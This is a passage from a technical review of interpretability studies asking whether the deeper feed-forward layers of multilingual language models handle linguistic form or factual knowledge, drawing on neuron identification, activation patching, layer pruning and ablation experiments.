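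The way researchers choose these neurons also affects the result. Tang and colleagues' method misses a neuron that is always active but more strongly in French than in English, because such a neuron has high entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of activations, including negative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the English neurons it found with their averages in other languages clearly harmed predictions of English. Doing the same to the English neurons chosen by two older methods had no measurable effect. The paper also found that most neurons for Chinese serve other languages too, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

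Some "language" neurons may respond to writing systems. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts in Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and repeated the search for language-specific neurons in four Llama and Gemma models. The original and rewritten texts activated largely separate sets of these neurons. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap peaked at about 0.3 near layer 9, where 1 would mean identical sets. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less. These neurons therefore depend on linguistic form, but more on spelling and vocabulary than on grammar.

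### When does the model settle on a language?

The middle layers still encode which language a text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the vectors for each language at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At layers 1, 8 and 16 (the last), at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

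They see this as evidence against a strict division between language-specific and shared layers. However, an average over so many sentences retains little of any one sentence's meaning. The test therefore shows that the language can still be identified from the vectors, but not whether it outweighs content. The same vectors could also contain a shared representation of content.

Activation patching can show at which layer each kind of information begins to affect the output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for passages that the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction but badly in another. A passage might, for example, translate well into English from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. One layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt. As a control, they used the state from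 a successful translation of a different passage. If both states have the same effect, they carry information about the language or the task. If only the state from the same passage helps, it carries the content.

Information became effective in this order:

1. **Layers 15–16:** When the successful translation was into English, copying its state switched the output to English, and a state from another passage worked just as well.
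2. **Layer 17:** The state from the matching passage began to improve the content, while one from a different passage made it worse.
3. **Layer 24:** The state began to determine which language other than English the model used.

A multiple-choice reading test also indicated that content arrives at layer 17. Copying the matching state produced correct answers 22% of the time at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, compared with about 26% for a state from another passage. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the exact layers differed.

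This is the best evidence that models determine some aspects of form after content. Gemma has the content at the position where it will write at about half its depth, but the choice among languages other than English takes effect only at about 70%. Content does not always come first, though, because the model defaults to English early. The experiment also moved the whole residual stream, so attention may account for much of this effect.

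### Is choosing words a specialisation in form?

A language model must end by converting its internal vectors into token scores, so finding this conversion in the last layers does not show that they specialise in form. The final residual stream has to separate " Paris" from " London", which is a choice of content, and from the Spanish " París", which is a choice of form. A neuron that promotes a single word could help with either choice.

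The deeper feed-forward layers would count as specialists in form only if they contributed more to choices such as "goes" or "goest" than to choices such as "Paris" or "London". Researchers could measure this from each layer's contribution to the scores. In the toy example from the first section, the gap between "Paris" and "London" grew from 4 to 8, so the feed-forward layer supplied half of the final gap. The same calculation for "goes" and "goest" would give the layer's share of that gap.

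Across many pairs of each kind, matched for word frequency, a general output stage should contribute about equally to both kinds, while a stage that specialises in form should contribute mainly to the pairs with the same content. None of the studies of late neurons described here made this comparison. Their results fit a general output stage at least as well as a specialised one, except where the model has to choose between languages.

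## What is lost when deeper layers are removed?

Some language models can lose up to half of their layers, mostly deeper ones, and still answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This suggests that many facts do not depend on the deeper layers, although the result changes with how researchers score the answers. The shortened models get worse at arithmetic and at predicting ordinary text. Experiments that remove only the feed-forward layers test more directly whether those layers handle linguistic form or factual knowledge. In one small model, removing the last few feed-forward layers made English verb endings less accurate but mostly did not affect the choice of verb.

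### Multiple-choice questions

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model answers factual questions equally well without a layer, it does not need that layer's weights to store the facts. They tested seven models with 32 to 80 layers.

To choose which layers to remove, they measured how much each block of consecutive layers turns the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters the block and y is the vector that leaves it, their angular distance is

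d(x, y) = (1/π) arccos(x·y / (|x||y|))

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers averaged it over sample texts, at the last token of each, and removed the block with the smallest average distance. These blocks were usually deep in the model, but the final layer changed the vector a lot, so the researchers had to keep it. They then "healed" each shortened model by briefly training it on web text.

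The main test was MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed almost constant as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from about 69%.

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
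| Qwen (7B and 14B) | 20% |

Healing improved these scores only modestly, so the extra training does not explain why the pruned models could still answer the questions. Gromov and colleagues conclude that either the shallower layers store much of the knowledge or training makes poor use of the deeper ones.

Other abilities declined sooner. Even after healing, the models' error in predicting web text rose steadily with the number of layers removed. Llama-2-70B immediately got worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage. Its MMLU accuracy held up even when it had to write out its reasoning first, so having to produce a long answer was not enough by itself to lower accuracy.

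If deeper layers handle linguistic form, removing them should worsen text prediction but leave factual answers intact, which is roughly what happened. However, Gromov and colleagues measured the error on web text across all tokens, without separating verb endings from names and dates, so the increase could come from lost facts as well as lost grammar. Performance in mathematics also declined, which shows that the removed layers did more than choose wording.

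### Scoring and the choice of layers

Multiple-choice scoring can hide a large loss. Suppose the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "London" 1%, while the shortened model gives them 2% and 1%. Both models pass if the scorer compares only the listed answers, but the shortened one would probably write something else if it had to generate an answer without a list of options.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers at different depths from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, only the removal of the earliest layers lowered scores much. Removing middle or deeper layers also caused substantial losses when the models had to write their answers.

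Song and colleagues attribute these losses to impaired reasoning and coherence over long passages. The model may instead have retained the right answer but written it in a form the scorer could not recognise. The scores do not distinguish such a failure of form from a lost fact.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points when the model had to find the value paired with a given key, while removing later layers made almost no difference. On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points without certain layers, and the important ones included layers 6, 23 and 35. The paper is inconsistent about which layers Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematical reasoning, naming middle and deep layers in one passage and shallow and middle layers in another.

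Song and colleagues removed single attention heads from the last of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers (layer 35, counting from 0), and some of the removals lowered accuracy by about 60 points. A deep layer can therefore be essential because of its attention, in which case removing the whole layer reveals little about its feed-forward part.

Choosing which layers to remove by angular distance can also mislead researchers. In the toy example from the first section, the feed-forward layer changed the residual stream from (3, 0, 2) to (4.5, 0, 4). The angular distance between these is only 0.04, yet the layer doubled the gap between the scores of "Paris" and "London". In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in a real model, the 32-layer OLMo. Layer 16 barely turned the residual stream, but removing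 it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

They then repeated the pruning experiment on Llama-3-8B, this time choosing layers by how much accuracy dropped when each was removed. With 22% of its layers removed, the model still scored above 75% on HellaSwag, compared with about 79% for the full model. Part of the earlier decline therefore came from a poor choice of layers.

When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and retrained ("healed") the model, choosing the layers at random worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully. So if a healed model performs well without some deep layers, that is weak evidence that deep layers in particular were dispensable.

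### Removing only feed-forward layers

Gromov and colleagues removed attention and feed-forward layers together. Studies that remove them separately suggest that models depend more on the feed-forward layers. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. It reports that skipping only feed-forward layers lowered average performance by 13.1% with 66% of the network left, while skipping only attention layers lowered it by 1.8%. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers matter more than attention, at least in the deeper parts of the network.

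The results for Mistral are more extreme. According to figures collected in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing four feed-forward layers cut its MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30%, while removing 12 attention layers left it above 60%.

This seems to contradict the finding that Mistral can lose about a third of its layers, including their feed-forward parts, without much harm. One possible explanation is that the four feed-forward layers were not all deep, since this kind of pruning selects layers by estimated importance, not depth. Another is that removing half of a layer disturbs the model in a way that removing all of it does not. *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) suggests that neighbouring layers can make up for a missing whole layer because they do similar work. In its tests on models with more than 5 billion weights, removing attention and feed-forward parts individually gave better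 task accuracy than removing whole layers, but worse predictions of ordinary text.

*BlockPruner* (2024) found that removing only attention did less harm than removing only feed-forward layers until about 17% of the model was gone. After that, removing more attention caused a sharp decline in performance. These pruning studies show that feed-forward layers matter, but none of them separates the loss of facts from the loss of grammar or style, so they don't show what the layers do.

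### Training without some feed-forward layers

The layers of a trained model depend on one another, so removing one can disrupt the others. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They left feed-forward layers out of some positions and widened the rest, so each model had about as many weights as a standard one. The remaining feed-forward layers were in the first, middle or final part of the network and covered 10% to 90% of its depth.

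Concentrating them in the middle 70% worked well at every size. The table gives the average relative improvement over a standard model:

| Model | Feed-forward layers in the middle 70% | Rank among the arrangements tested |
|---|---|---|
| 285 million weights, 12 layers | +3.78% | Third |
| 570 million weights, 24 layers | +1.81% | First |
| 570 million weights, 40 layers | +3.36% | Second |
| 1.2 billion weights, 40 layers | +1.29% | First of three |

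The largest of these models also improved by 3.06% on zsRE, a test of factual questions. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers nearest the input and output may be redundant, because those in the middle can perform their functions instead.

The middle 70% of a 40-layer model still includes 14 of the 20 deeper layers, so the result concerns the last few layers more than the second half as a whole.

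Another of their 1.2-billion-weight models had feed-forward layers only in the first 70% of the network, so the last 12 of its 40 layers had none. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 0.30% better than the standard model's, and its average score was 0.69% better. It should have predicted text badly if it needed deep feed-forward layers to choose its wording, so a model can evidently learn to handle wording without them. A standard model might still use its deep feed-forward layers for wording because they are there.

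### English and Chinese verbs

A comparison of English and Chinese gives the best evidence that late feed-forward layers handle form. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which has 24 layers. They gave it prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". They also translated the prompts into Chinese, where the verb has the same form in both sentences.

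The researchers then switched off the feed-forward layers from layer 20 onwards. The range is 20–24 in the paper's text but 20–23 in a caption. Counting from 0, the last layer is 23.

| Measure | All layers | Late feed-forward layers off |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form more likely than present form | 97.44% | 47.44% |
| English: past form is the top prediction | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | 25.08% | 24.19% |

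English and Chinese both require the model to repeat the verb, but only English requires it to change the ending. If the late layers supplied the verb itself, removing them should have hurt performance in Chinese too. Without these layers, the model chose between "walk" and "walked" no better than chance. In one published example, "visited" fell one place in the ranking while forms such as "visit" and "visits" moved up, so the model still had the right verb but had trouble with its form.

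The verb apparently came from attention. Zhang and colleagues found three attention heads in layer 21 that promote the verb from the first sentence, along with its other forms and related words. Switching off these heads worsened performance in both languages.

The experiment is small, with only 62 verbs. In Chinese, the model's top prediction was right for about 16 of them before the ablation and 15 after, so accuracy had less room to fall than in English. Chinese has no counterpart to the 97.44% because it has no separate past form to compare. The English accuracies cannot come from 62 verbs. They match 76 and 37 correct answers out of 78, so Zhang and colleagues may have used a different list for that measure.

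A more important limitation is that the verb was already in the prompt, so the Chinese task tests copying rather than factual recall. Switching off the same layers might also stop the model from completing "The capital of France is", but the experiment included no such prompts. The experiment shows that late feed-forward layers help with one kind of inflection in one small model, but it doesn't show that inflection is most of what they do.

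### Damage that resembles aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion weights each and looked for similar symptoms in the models' output. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, which have 16 layers, and Gemma 3, which has 26.

In each test, the researchers zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one table of one layer. Four of the seven tables they tested belong to attention and three to the feed-forward layer. The damaged model then answered 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a childhood memory, and another AI model checked each response for 21 symptoms.

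Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention damage. The clearest difference was in responses with an unclear meaning, which were 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage. In an extreme case, a Gemma model with damage to its first feed-forward layer just repeated the word "the". Roll and colleagues associate attention damage more with phonology and fluency. But in their matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one percentage point more common after feed-forward damage.

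The results by depth combine both kinds of damage. Semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning, were most common after damage to the first half of the model. Several syntactic symptoms, including missing function words and word endings, peaked in the very first layers. Phonological symptoms (in written text, errors such as invented words that resemble real ones) and fluency symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through. Damage to a single layer beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect.

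Grammar suffered most from early damage, so these results do not fit a simple division in which early layers handle knowledge and later layers handle form. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers work out meaning and syntax, and later ones turn the result into text. However, they scaled each symptom to its own highest and lowest rates, which makes rare symptoms look as prominent as common ones. Phonological symptoms occurred at an average rate of only 0.2%, so their peak may depend on a few responses. Roll and colleagues treat the depth results as exploratory.

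A smaller test used 70 questions about syntax and meaning on Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Setting 75% of one feed-forward table to zero in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30.0 on meaning. The average losses for layers 7, 18 and 28 were 17.5 and 10.0 points, exactly a third as large, so the same damage in the two deeper layers caused no net loss. In this model, at least, an early feed-forward layer was far more important for basic grammar than a deep one.

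### Memorised idioms

Idioms are a useful test because a model has to learn their exact wording. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 of them, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", and left out those whose last word is easy to guess from the others. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, correctly completed 364.

The logit lens showed that the early layers moved the right word to the top of the ranking while its probability was still low. The later layers then raised that probability to more than 60% on average.

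The researchers switched off feed-forward neurons in up to three consecutive layers at a time, using 100 idioms the model had memorised. In each layer, they switched off either the ten neurons that contributed most or every neuron except those ten. Switching off all but the top ten in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, this seldom changed the predicted word and mostly just lowered its probability.

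Completing an idiom counts as linguistic form, so this result is evidence against the idea that wording depends mainly on deep feed-forward layers. It is also consistent with causal tracing of stock phrases in GPT-2 XL, where the relevant information moved in relatively early layers.

Factual completions went through the same two phases. Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens to 786 factual statements that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly, such as one about the native language of the actor Jean Marais. The answer reached the top of the ranking around layer 16, and its probability then rose quickly. The upper layers therefore seem to strengthen a leading candidate whether it completes a phrase or a fact, much as in the later stages that Lad and colleagues propose. Haviv and colleagues did not switch off neurons for the factual statements, so the evidence for dependence on early feed-forward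 layers is weaker for facts than for idioms.

In the last two layers, the average probability of the factual answer fell from 62% to 21%. Haviv and colleagues checked 100 statements and found that 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five predictions. The last layers may have been spreading probability over different ways to continue the sentence, which would be at least partly a choice of form.

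### Why ablation can mislead

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a loss, may have affected some of these results. In a model with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after switching off parts of a single layer, but did find them after damaging several layers together. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important.

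Setting weights to zero can also exaggerate the damage by creating unnatural internal states. Roll and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing weights with the average of their table instead, and got similar results. But those averages were only about 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced, so this was almost the same as setting the weights to zero.

The apparent loss also depends on the benchmark. MMLU scores only whether a model picks the right option, so it misses any decline in the model's writing. The aphasia test detects missing words and broken grammar, but not a shift from formal to casual English. The ablation of "Bartleby" neurons included a measure of style, but it was too crude.

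None of these studies compares how much removing deeper layers hurts performance on archaic and modern text. A researcher could test this on the matched archaic and modern texts proposed earlier, by removing only the deeper feed-forward layers, a few at a time, and measuring how much the prediction error rises on each version. Removing the same number of earlier feed-forward layers would serve as a control.

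Archaic text is harder to predict even for a model with all its layers, so the increase in error after layers are removed matters more than the final error. The researcher should also measure this increase separately for words such as "goest" and "Paris" within the archaic text. It should be larger for "goest" if the deeper layers handle linguistic form, and larger for "Paris" if they handle factual knowledge.
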